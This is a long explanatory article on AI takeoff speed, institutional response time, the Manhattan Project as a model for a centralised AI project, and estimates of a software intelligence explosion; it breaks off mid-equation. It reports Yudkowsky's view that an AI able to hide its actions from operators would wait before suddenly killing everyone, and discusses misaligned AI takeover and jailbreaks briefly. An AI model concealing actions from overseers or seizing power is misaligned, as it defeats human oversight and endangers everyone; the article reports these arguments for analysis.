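# Takeoff speed, government projects and the deployment of transformative technology

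## What takeoff speed means and why response time matters

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the passage from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI that far exceeds them, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. The speed matters to politics because governments, courts and companies work at a human pace and may have no time to act if a technology upsets the balance of power within months. It also matters whether many firms compete to build the technology or one state gathers the work into a single project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Most recent writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best human minds. Nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, so the literature consists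 largely of definitions, models and historical comparisons.

### Measuring a takeoff

The best-known account of takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. People have time to adapt to a slow takeoff, but the outcome of a fast one may be settled before anyone notices anything odd, so it depends on preparations already made. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, reports that Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one, but it finds his argument for speed unconvincing. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* is blunter about the fastest case, arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not run on a scale of hours or days.

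Even if that objection is right, it doesn't affect Bostrom's middle category, which accounts for much of the political difficulty. "Months or years" covers both a nine-month takeoff and a five-year one, which are very different for a legislature. From here on, a fast takeoff means one lasting about a year or less, and a slow takeoff means one lasting several years or longer, except where an author defines the terms differently.

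Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on economic output. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. At growth of 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even in Christiano's "slow" case the world economy grows about six times as fast as it would at 3 percent.

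It can also arrive with little notice. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100 for simplicity, the figures run like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
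| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this takeoff counts as slow under the test. Yet an official reading the statistics at the end of year 1 would see nothing unusual, and by the end of year 5 the economy has doubled within twelve months. The four-year doubling gives no useful warning either, because it finishes just as the one-year doubling begins.

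Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the fast view, doubts that the statistics would give even this much warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his replies to Christiano's proposal, he expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until a superintelligent AI abruptly kills everyone. He argues that regulation and reluctance would keep weaker systems out of most of the economy, and that an AI that could hide most but not all of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait. Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, so that people are already alarmed when the most dangerous systems appear. Yudkowsky replies that everyone could see the Covid crisis, yet the American drug regulator carried on at its usual pace. One can reject his forecast and still accept that alarm does not guarantee a quick decision.

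Tom Davidson used a different measure of takeoff speed in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This period starts well before AI matches human experts, so its length is not directly comparable with a takeoff time on Bostrom's measure.

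### Speed, date and sudden jumps

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it begins. A takeoff could start next year and take a decade, or start in 2060 and take a month. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that people predictably hear "slow" as a claim that powerful AI is far off. Yet some writers want takeoff to start early because they want it to be slow. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so it makes sense to give up time beforehand for a longer takeoff. It is less clear whether starting early would actually lengthen the takeoff. If it didn't, it would only reduce the time available to prepare.

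Speed is also distinct from continuity, which describes whether abilities improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains that a fast takeoff can still be continuous if progress passes quickly through every intermediate stage. An institution would then see intermediate signs but have little time to use them, whereas a sudden jump would give it none. CeSIA's example is the jailbreak, a trick that gets a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers today find such tricks after release and patch them in the next version. If each version were far more powerful than the last, they might have to find them all before release.

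### The response-time condition

An institution's response time is the time it needs to notice a development, decide what to do and carry it out. Its warning time runs from the first sign it could act on to the last moment when acting still helps. The institution can respond in time only if its warning time is longer than its response time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs 3 months to notice that AI has begun to improve unusually fast, 9 months to decide on a measure and 12 months to put it into effect, for a total response time of 24 months. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the warning time equals the length of the takeoff. In a five-year takeoff, the measure is in force after two years, with three years remaining. If it turns out badly, the government has time to repeat the whole process and still have a year left. A nine-month takeoff ends when the government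 is six months into its nine-month decision, so the measure takes effect 15 months too late. Even if every stage took half as long, the response would take 12 months and still be three months late.

The simplification can understate how long a government has to respond, because warning signs may appear before AI reaches human level. It can also overstate that time, because the last chance to act usefully may come early in the takeoff, for instance if one group has by then gained control of the systems that matter.

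Preparation shortens the response by moving some of the work to before the warning starts. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger point, such as when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. They worry that each advance will look modest by itself, so no consensus will ever form that something serious is under way. They also mention "if-then" commitments, which are measures that an organisation promises to take if a particular sign appears and that require little before then.

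Suppose the same government has already settled on such a trigger, passed the law that takes effect when it is met, and hired and equipped the people who will enforce it. Confirming the trigger might now take one month, the formal decision one month and the remaining practical work four. The total response time is six months, which is shorter than a nine-month takeoff. Officials did most of the other 18 months of work earlier, when a delay did little harm. But they had to guess correctly what they would face, and if they wrote the law for the wrong danger, the response would again take 24 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many developments will be unforeseeable, so they favour preparations that would help with almost anything, such as removing the rules that in 2025 kept civil servants in sensitive posts from using the most capable AI models.

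### A century compressed into a decade

In the invented numbers, the government's pace stays constant while the technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend that assumption with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries, inventions and political movements of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. In this imagined timeline, nuclear fission is discovered in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days later. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later a bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929.

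The most telling case is the Cuban missile crisis. At the compressed pace, it comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

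The speed-up causes trouble because some things stay slow. If everything had sped up together, including human thought, the only difference would have been that the same events happened sooner. But people cannot learn, argue or build trust ten times faster just because their laboratories produce results ten times faster, and many institutions run on fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Covid pandemic, when the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. They suggest that one possible reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They also restate the thought experiment so that technology advances as it really did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

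This is a forecast only if AI will in fact speed up research about tenfold, which rests on disputed estimates of how fast AI could improve itself. The authors expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to move fastest, while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, lag behind. A medicines regulator might therefore have years to adjust, while an agency responsible for computer security might have weeks. Capable AI advisers could help governments notice problems and make decisions sooner, though officials would still need time to consider each choice and fit it into official schedules. How much of a government's usual delay is necessary, and how much is habit it would drop in an emergency, is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot settle.

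### Leaving the decisions to later AI

According to one argument, alignment is the only preparation for superintelligence worth making now. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would take over, and no other preparation would have mattered. People could ask an aligned one to solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and that problems likely to appear late, such as those of advanced nanotechnology, can mostly wait. But they object that some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use AI of middling ability to seize a country or a company, and nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the group would control it. They expect this danger to come sooner than a takeover by AI itself,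 since AI can more easily help people who already hold some power than start from nothing.

Other solutions have to begin early because they take years even with good advice. States need time to negotiate treaties, and officials need time to learn enough to judge what an adviser tells them. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so those in office when a fast takeoff begins will probably still be there when it ends. They may also not get good advice, because procurement rules forbid the tool or because they distrust it.

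The most interesting part of the reply concerns bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, and so agree now that the winner will share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to sign such an agreement. But it would also have no obvious reason to honour one it had already signed, so an early agreement achieves little unless something binds the winner afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard and suggest that AI itself might help, though the solution would then depend partly on AI. Their case is stronger on delays, because a treaty nobody has begun to negotiate will not be ready in nine months, however the winner would behave.

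### Advantage, elites and centralised projects

The winner of such a race would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the term is Bostrom's. People who favour a race tend to prefer milder phrases, such as "robust military superiority", which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has used. The advantage is relative to what others have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

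The faster the takeoff, the larger the technological advantage a project gets from a given lead over the next one. At ordinary rates of progress, a six-month lead amounts to six months' worth of technology. If progress is ten times faster, the same lead amounts to five years of progress at the old rate. The leading project could use that advantage to slow down while the technology is at its most dangerous, or to overpower everyone else.

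The choice would fall to elites, here meaning the few political, military, business and scientific leaders who decide how a technology is built and used. Even fewer people would decide in a centralised project, which a government runs or closely directs and which replaces several competing developers. Supporters argue that centralising would reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it could also make it easier for a few people to take power.

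## The Manhattan Project and the decisions on how to use the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project was the American army's programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It is the standard example of a centralised project. A group small enough to fit around one table made most of its important decisions. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Ord (2022) regards its history as something of a natural experiment. All five major powers in the war started atomic programmes, but only the United States, with British help, had a weapon before the war ended.

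### From a letter to a crash programme

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Within weeks several physicists saw that each split might release more neutrons, which could split more nuclei, and that such a chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who set up a Uranium Committee that October.

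The committee wasted most of this early start. By Ord's figures, the Americans spent only $15 million over the next three years. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, who led the committee, received a British report that a bomb was feasible and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They learned what was in it because Mark Oliphant, an Australian working in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied.

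On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to get permission before starting production, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He also chose who would discuss policy. The US Department of Energy lists the members of what became the Top Policy Group as Wallace, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff George Marshall and the chemist James Conant. In Britain, scientists advised on how to use the weapon as well as how to make it. Roosevelt did not want American scientists to do the same, and Bush told them to stay out of policy altogether. Ord thinks excluding them was a large mistake, because the politicians spent very little time on the subject and the scientists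 had many of the best ideas about it.

Bush began bringing army engineers into the meetings in March 1942. According to Atomic Archive, the army got the project because it knew how to build large plants and the work needed military security. General Leslie Groves took command in September, with the highest priority for scarce materials. On 2 December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and Atomic Archive reports that Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December. The bombing of Hiroshima came two years and eight months after Fermi's experiment, and about six and a half years after the discovery of fission.

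### The money, and what Congress and Truman knew

Ord counts $1.83 billion of spending on the Manhattan Project up to the end of August 1945, including the cost of adapting the bombers. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Both put the peak year at about 0.4 percent of national output, which would be roughly $120 billion today. The workforce reached 125,000 in June 1944, almost one American in a thousand, and poor working conditions caused such high turnover that about 500,000 people worked on the project in total. Even so, the whole project cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and the United States spent three times as much on tanks.

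Most of the money went on factories. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and separating it took about 60 percent of the budget. The alternative was to make plutonium in nuclear reactors. Nobody knew which route would work, so Groves paid for both, including several ways of separating uranium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4 percent of the cost. The British report of 1941 had estimated that a suitable uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

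Bush guessed in December 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes how the total then grew fivefold in secret. An openly funded programme would have had to explain such an overrun. Bush had warned Roosevelt that defending a funding request before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy, so the early money came from funds the president could spend at his discretion. Later money came from general army appropriations.

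Accounts differ on how much Congress knew. The Congressional Research Service follows Groves, who wrote that congressional leaders gave the War Department a blank cheque in February 1944 while "completely in the dark". But Patterson (1945), writing to Stimson as Under Secretary of War, recalled that Stimson had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders, that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" at secret sessions of a House subcommittee, and that members had heard a good deal from their constituents. Patterson had an interest in stressing how much Congress knew, since his department would eventually have to account for the money. Even in his account, Congress never debated whether to build the bomb or what to do with it.

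Harry Truman was one of those whom the War Department turned away. *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, from the National Constitution Center, recounts that he was investigating waste in war production as a senator when Stimson persuaded him to drop his questions about the project. He became Vice-President in January 1945 knowing almost nothing more. His first full briefing came on 25 April, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death had made him president and 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Most Awful Responsibility* reproduces the papers from that meeting with Wellerstein's notes. Groves brought 23 pages, Truman complained that he didn't like reading papers, and they finished within 45 minutes. Stimson's shorter memo warned that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation and that the United States could not expect to remain its only owner.

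The Soviet government had known for years. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, sent it a summary of the British report that Briggs had filed away. Wellerstein points out that the secrecy kept Congress and the American public from learning about the project but did not keep Stalin from learning about it.

### The Interim Committee and the scientists' alternatives

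By the time of Truman's briefing, officials had been discussing targets for about two years. In minutes from May 1943, Groves recorded that he and four others favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet in Truk harbour, in the Pacific, where it would sink in deep water if it failed to explode. They also thought the Japanese less likely than the Germans to learn anything from a dud. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed privately that they might use the bomb on Japan after "mature consideration". Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never mounted a full production programme, and work continued after it surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had left Los Alamos late in 1944 once he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him.

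In early May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise Truman. He chaired it, and its members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the navy and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Its written task, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, covered wartime controls, publicity, and post-war research and law, but didn't explicitly include whether to use the bomb. The committee did discuss how to use it, and four scientific advisers took part: Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur.

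The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* describes the meeting of 31 May. Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first. Others objected that it might not go off, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the bomb would lose its shock value if the Japanese were warned. The group settled on bombing a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without warning. Stimson took that advice to Truman on 6 June.

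Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory heard of the conclusions and wrote their own report, known as the Franck Report after James Franck, who chaired the group. They argued that an unannounced attack would set off an arms race, which only international control could prevent. They also argued that other countries would hardly trust a proposal for such control from a government that had just used the bomb without warning. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan.

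Their only official route to the Interim Committee was through its four advisers, who disagreed with them. The Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it and inviting their suggestions on cooperation, but could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee agreed about the demonstration but weakened the advice on the allies, recommending only that Truman mention to Stalin that the United States was preparing a new kind of weapon. Six days later Bard changed his mind and asked for Japan to have a few days' warning, but his request had no effect. The Americans had promised to seek Britain's consent to using the bomb, and the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) record that Britain gave it on 4 July.

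Szilard made a last attempt on 17 July with a petition that 69 colleagues also signed. It asked Truman to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms and still refused to surrender. Groves held it back until 1 August, and it never reached Truman. Ord reports that its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

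The objections to a demonstration were reasonable in May, when nobody had exploded a bomb and there would be only two or three to spare. They were weaker after the first test, Trinity, succeeded on 16 July. Three days later, four members of the Interim Committee (1945) met. Their notes show that they agreed to send Oppenheimer a letter of congratulation and then discussed post-war legislation, without returning to the question of a warning.

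The project's cost may also have influenced the decision to use the bomb. Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. If he remembered correctly, the early decision to keep Congress out gave officials a reason to use the bomb, since a dramatic result was the easiest way to justify spending that nobody had openly approved.

### Whether there was a decision to use the bomb

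A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. According to Ord, the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 by the end of the year, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60 percent as many. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The Soviet Union had entered the war against Japan between the Hiroshima bombing and the surrender, and historians still argue over whether its entry or the atomic bombings mattered more.

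They also argue over whether Truman ever decided to drop the bombs. In the familiar account, he weighed the bomb against a bloody invasion and chose the bomb. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (2025) traces this account largely to a 1947 *Harper's* article in which Stimson defended a policy he had helped to make. Truman encouraged the same view. In a speech he drafted in December 1945, he called using the bomb the most terrible decision a man had ever had to make.

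The surviving papers record no single moment of decision. Groves told an interviewer around 1963 that no president had written a formal paper naming a place and a date. The War Department completed the strike order on 25 July, directing the air force to drop the first bomb when the weather allowed after about 3 August and further bombs as they became ready. Bombing Nagasaki therefore required no new decision.

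Wellerstein doubts that Truman understood that two bombs would fall so close together. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave dates only for plutonium bombs, the first expected to be ready in early August and the next around 24 August. The following day Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". On The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein suggests that Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city with a base in it. Stimson had persuaded him to spare Kyoto by stressing that it was a civilian city, and Truman may have read too much into the contrast. Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars don't read the journal this way.

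A good reply to him, based partly on the same documents, is that letting someone else's plan go ahead is still a choice. Truman discussed the targets, saw the schedule and told Stimson he was "highly delighted" with it. He could have stopped the bombing on any day before 6 August. His clearest personal intervention was to halt the atomic bombing. On 10 August Groves reported that another bomb could be ready within about a week, and Marshall wrote on the memo that no one was to drop it without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered a stop because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

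American presidents have kept sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons since that order, even after the emergency ended. The rule was first meant to restrain the use of the bomb, but it now also allows one person to start a nuclear war.

### Civilian control and permanent secrecy

The Interim Committee's notes of 19 July also record the start of the dispute over who would run atomic energy in peacetime. Two War Department lawyers had drafted a bill to create a nine-member commission that included four serving officers. Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Kenneth Royall, one of the drafters, answered that strong military representation would get the bill through Congress faster. Conant also worried about the commission's sweeping powers over university research, and Bush thought the censorship rules were too broad.

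In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a version of this bill, with the War Department's support. May's committee planned to finish its public hearings in a single day. Scientists from the project, now free to speak in public, organised against the bill and lobbied Congress and the newspapers. Senator Brien McMahon offered a civilian alternative in December, and Truman switched his support to it. He signed the resulting Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians, advised by a military committee. The commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

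This reversed what insiders had planned, and it was possible because the subject had become public. The insiders got more of what they wanted on secrecy. Congress tightened McMahon's bill after news broke in February 1946 that Soviet spies had penetrated atomic research in Canada. The Act defined "restricted data" as all information on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, unless the commission chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

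The Act also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain built its own and tested it in 1952. Within the United States, the government kept ownership of all nuclear fuel, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The secrecy rule is still in force. In 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing a journalist's article on the hydrogen bomb, which was based on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

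### A submarine engine becomes the standard power station

An early choice can also persist without any law behind it, as the economist Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 study of how the light-water reactor came to dominate nuclear power. In this design, ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. Other designs slow the neutrons with graphite or heavy water, and some can run on natural uranium. A light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which was hard to get almost anywhere except in the United States, where the wartime plants already produced it.

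Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the American navy's reactor programme, chose light water because it suited a submarine, where compactness matters more than cost. His first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, to show that the United States led in peaceful uses of the atom. Rickover's team adapted a reactor design from a cancelled aircraft carrier, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

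The light-water reactor's early lead then grew. Builders learned from each reactor, which made the next one cheaper and less risky, so buyers preferred the design that builders had the most experience with. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse tried to secure the market by offering complete light-water stations at fixed prices, and they lost money on them. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water around 1969. Today most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors.

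Cowan notes that many engineers considered other designs better, but his theory doesn't depend on their being right. It shows only that an inferior design can win if it gets enough experience first, and nobody gave the alternatives the same money and practice. Lock-in also had limits, since Canada successfully developed heavy-water reactors and Britain stayed with gas cooling into the 1980s. Still, Rickover was choosing a reactor to power a submarine, and nobody asked him or anyone else at the time which design would be best for generating electricity over the next century.

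### What four years of monopoly bought

The Interim Committee had expected the United States to stay three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Ord cites a common estimate that spying saved it one or two years. The attack on Hiroshima also helped, because it proved that a bomb would work. Until then, any government that started a programme risked spending a fortune without getting a bomb. The Soviet government expanded its programme immediately after the attack.

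The US government itself published details that were useful to the Soviet Union. On 12 August 1945 it released an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, partly to define what scientists could and could not discuss. The first printing mentioned a problem that can shut down a reactor, and officials removed the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

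Stimson told the cabinet on 21 September 1945 that there was no secret to give away because it would give itself away, according to notes the Truman Library published as *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson disagreed. Wellerstein thinks that belief in a single atomic "secret", and in a lasting monopoly, badly misdirected American policy after the war. The United States did offer to put atomic energy under international control in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

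The atomic monopoly gave the United States enough confidence to send most of its soldiers home while a larger Soviet army remained in Europe, and it may have discouraged Stalin from risking a war. But it did not get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe or prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Nor did it deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin that June, and the Americans had to use cargo planes to break the blockade.

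Some people wanted to use the American monopoly on the bomb before it ended. They argued that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb and that a later war would be far worse, so it was better to threaten or fight at once. Groves wrote in early 1946 that, if the country were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons once that power began making them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the plutonium bomb, favoured striking early.

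A practical objection to preventive war was that the United States had few bombs. It held about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and it would have needed time to assemble them. Soviet forces might have overrun western Europe in response, and after a victory someone would have had to occupy the largest country in the world. There were moral objections too. Truman never adopted the idea, and in September 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

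The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was therefore not yet a decisive strategic advantage. In 1948 the United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but it probably could not have dominated it. By the mid-1950s the United States had a much larger arsenal, but the Soviet Union could strike back.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ord compares the development of the atomic bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby land, and warns against using it as a map for later technologies. He points out that the world is not on the brink of total war, that AI is not simply a weapon, and that companies may matter more than national programmes.

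Ownership is the most obvious difference. In the 1940s the army hired firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide to build and run plants, but the government paid for the plants and owned what they produced. Private companies own the leading AI systems and much of the hardware, so a government that wanted a centralised project would first have to buy, hire or commandeer them. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* includes this pooling of private resources in its definition of such a project.

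Commercial use changes who knows about a technology. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the government was the bomb's only customer. Nobody outside the government needed to know about the bomb, and the public first learned of it when Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. AI companies have to show their products to sell them, so legislators can try many of these systems. That makes it harder to shut Congress out, unless the most capable systems stay inside the company or government that built them. Sales also create customers and investors who lose money if a government slows development. Groves had no such customers or investors.

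An AI model is also easier to copy than the bomb was. Soviet spies passed on perhaps 10,000 pages about the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and train a workforce before it could test one. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them needs only enough computers to run the model. Ord expects that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He concludes that researchers can't leave work on safety until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because rivals would be too close behind to allow a pause. The theft of a finished model would make that problem worse, since it could erase a lead of years in a day.

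The Manhattan Project also illustrates the risk of checking safety in secret. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it could not, but because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed their work. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, which exploded with three times the expected force. Ord suggests that a second team should have checked the 1942 result independently, and that another should have been assigned to argue against going ahead. An AI company or state project could do both without publishing anything.

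It is harder to say whether the Americans should have built the bomb at all. They raced against a German programme that never came close. But *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come a few years later, probably in several countries at about the same time, and leaves open whether that would have been better. Both supporters and opponents of a race to AGI can find some support in this history. Those working on the bomb had a reasonable fear and poor information, and few of them reconsidered their reasons when the information improved.

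The Manhattan Project is a much less useful comparison for takeoff speed. Plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT by weight, which was a sudden jump, but Ord finds no jump when the two are compared by cost. Firebombing had also already killed about 100,000 people in a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945. More importantly, an atomic bomb does not speed up the design of the next one. The Soviet Union could catch up in four years partly because the United States was still advancing at the pace of human scientists and construction crews. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the leading project may advance faster than that.

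## How fast AI could improve itself

Companies already use AI to help build the next generation of AI. If AI did all of that research, every improvement would also produce better researchers, and progress could speed up even with a fixed amount of computing hardware. Such an acceleration, driven by AI improving AI software, is called a software intelligence explosion. Better hardware would also help, but building the necessary factories and data centres usually takes years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately.

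Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how fast AI could improve itself in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They call the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact figures. The calculation is still useful because it separates the things one would need to know and shows which matter most.

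### The starting point and the three unknowns

The simulation begins when an AI company fully automates its research, which Davidson and Houlden define as being able to replace every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company's hardware doesn't grow after that and that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check its safety or take legal advice, so the model estimates how fast progress could go without such pauses.

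The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves just after full automation than it did in 2020 to 2024. Thirty times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast do 900 times as much thinking, but one simple economic calculation gives a speed-up of only about 15. The extra researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same computers, and the faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5. Surveys of AI researchers produced answers between 10 and 28, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because they expect weaker AI to have already found many of the easy improvements.

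The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. A doubling in quality is as useful for research as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good. The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The last unknown is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 during a lifetime of learning, so AI would need to improve by about four orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person, and they allow for two to six. They then add four to ten more for ways in which software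 could beat the brain. For example, people see rather little data, and most of it has nothing to do with their jobs. These advantages originally added up to as many as 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden lowered the total because they suspected they had counted some gains twice. For comparison, the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years.

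They convert these distances into years using effective compute, the computing power used to develop a model, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and they attribute half of that growth to software. One order of magnitude is therefore about a year of recent progress, and the limits are 6 to 16 years away at that pace.

### Why progress speeds up or slows down

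The model adapts an equation that economists use for research in general. Let S be the level of software, L the amount of thinking that goes into improving it, and C the computing power available for experiments. Leaving out constants that only set the scale, the equation is:

speed of improvement = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

Davidson and Houlden set the exponent α (alpha), the weight of thinking relative to experiments, at 0.5. They set λ (lambda) at 0.6. Because λ is below 1, doubling the research effort at any one time makes progress less than twice as fast. The last exponent, β (beta), reflects how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Their median estimates imply a value of 0.25.

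Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much thinking on the same hardware, so L grows in proportion to S. C stays constant. Replacing L with S and dropping C leaves:

speed of improvement ∝ S^(αλ) × S^(1−β)

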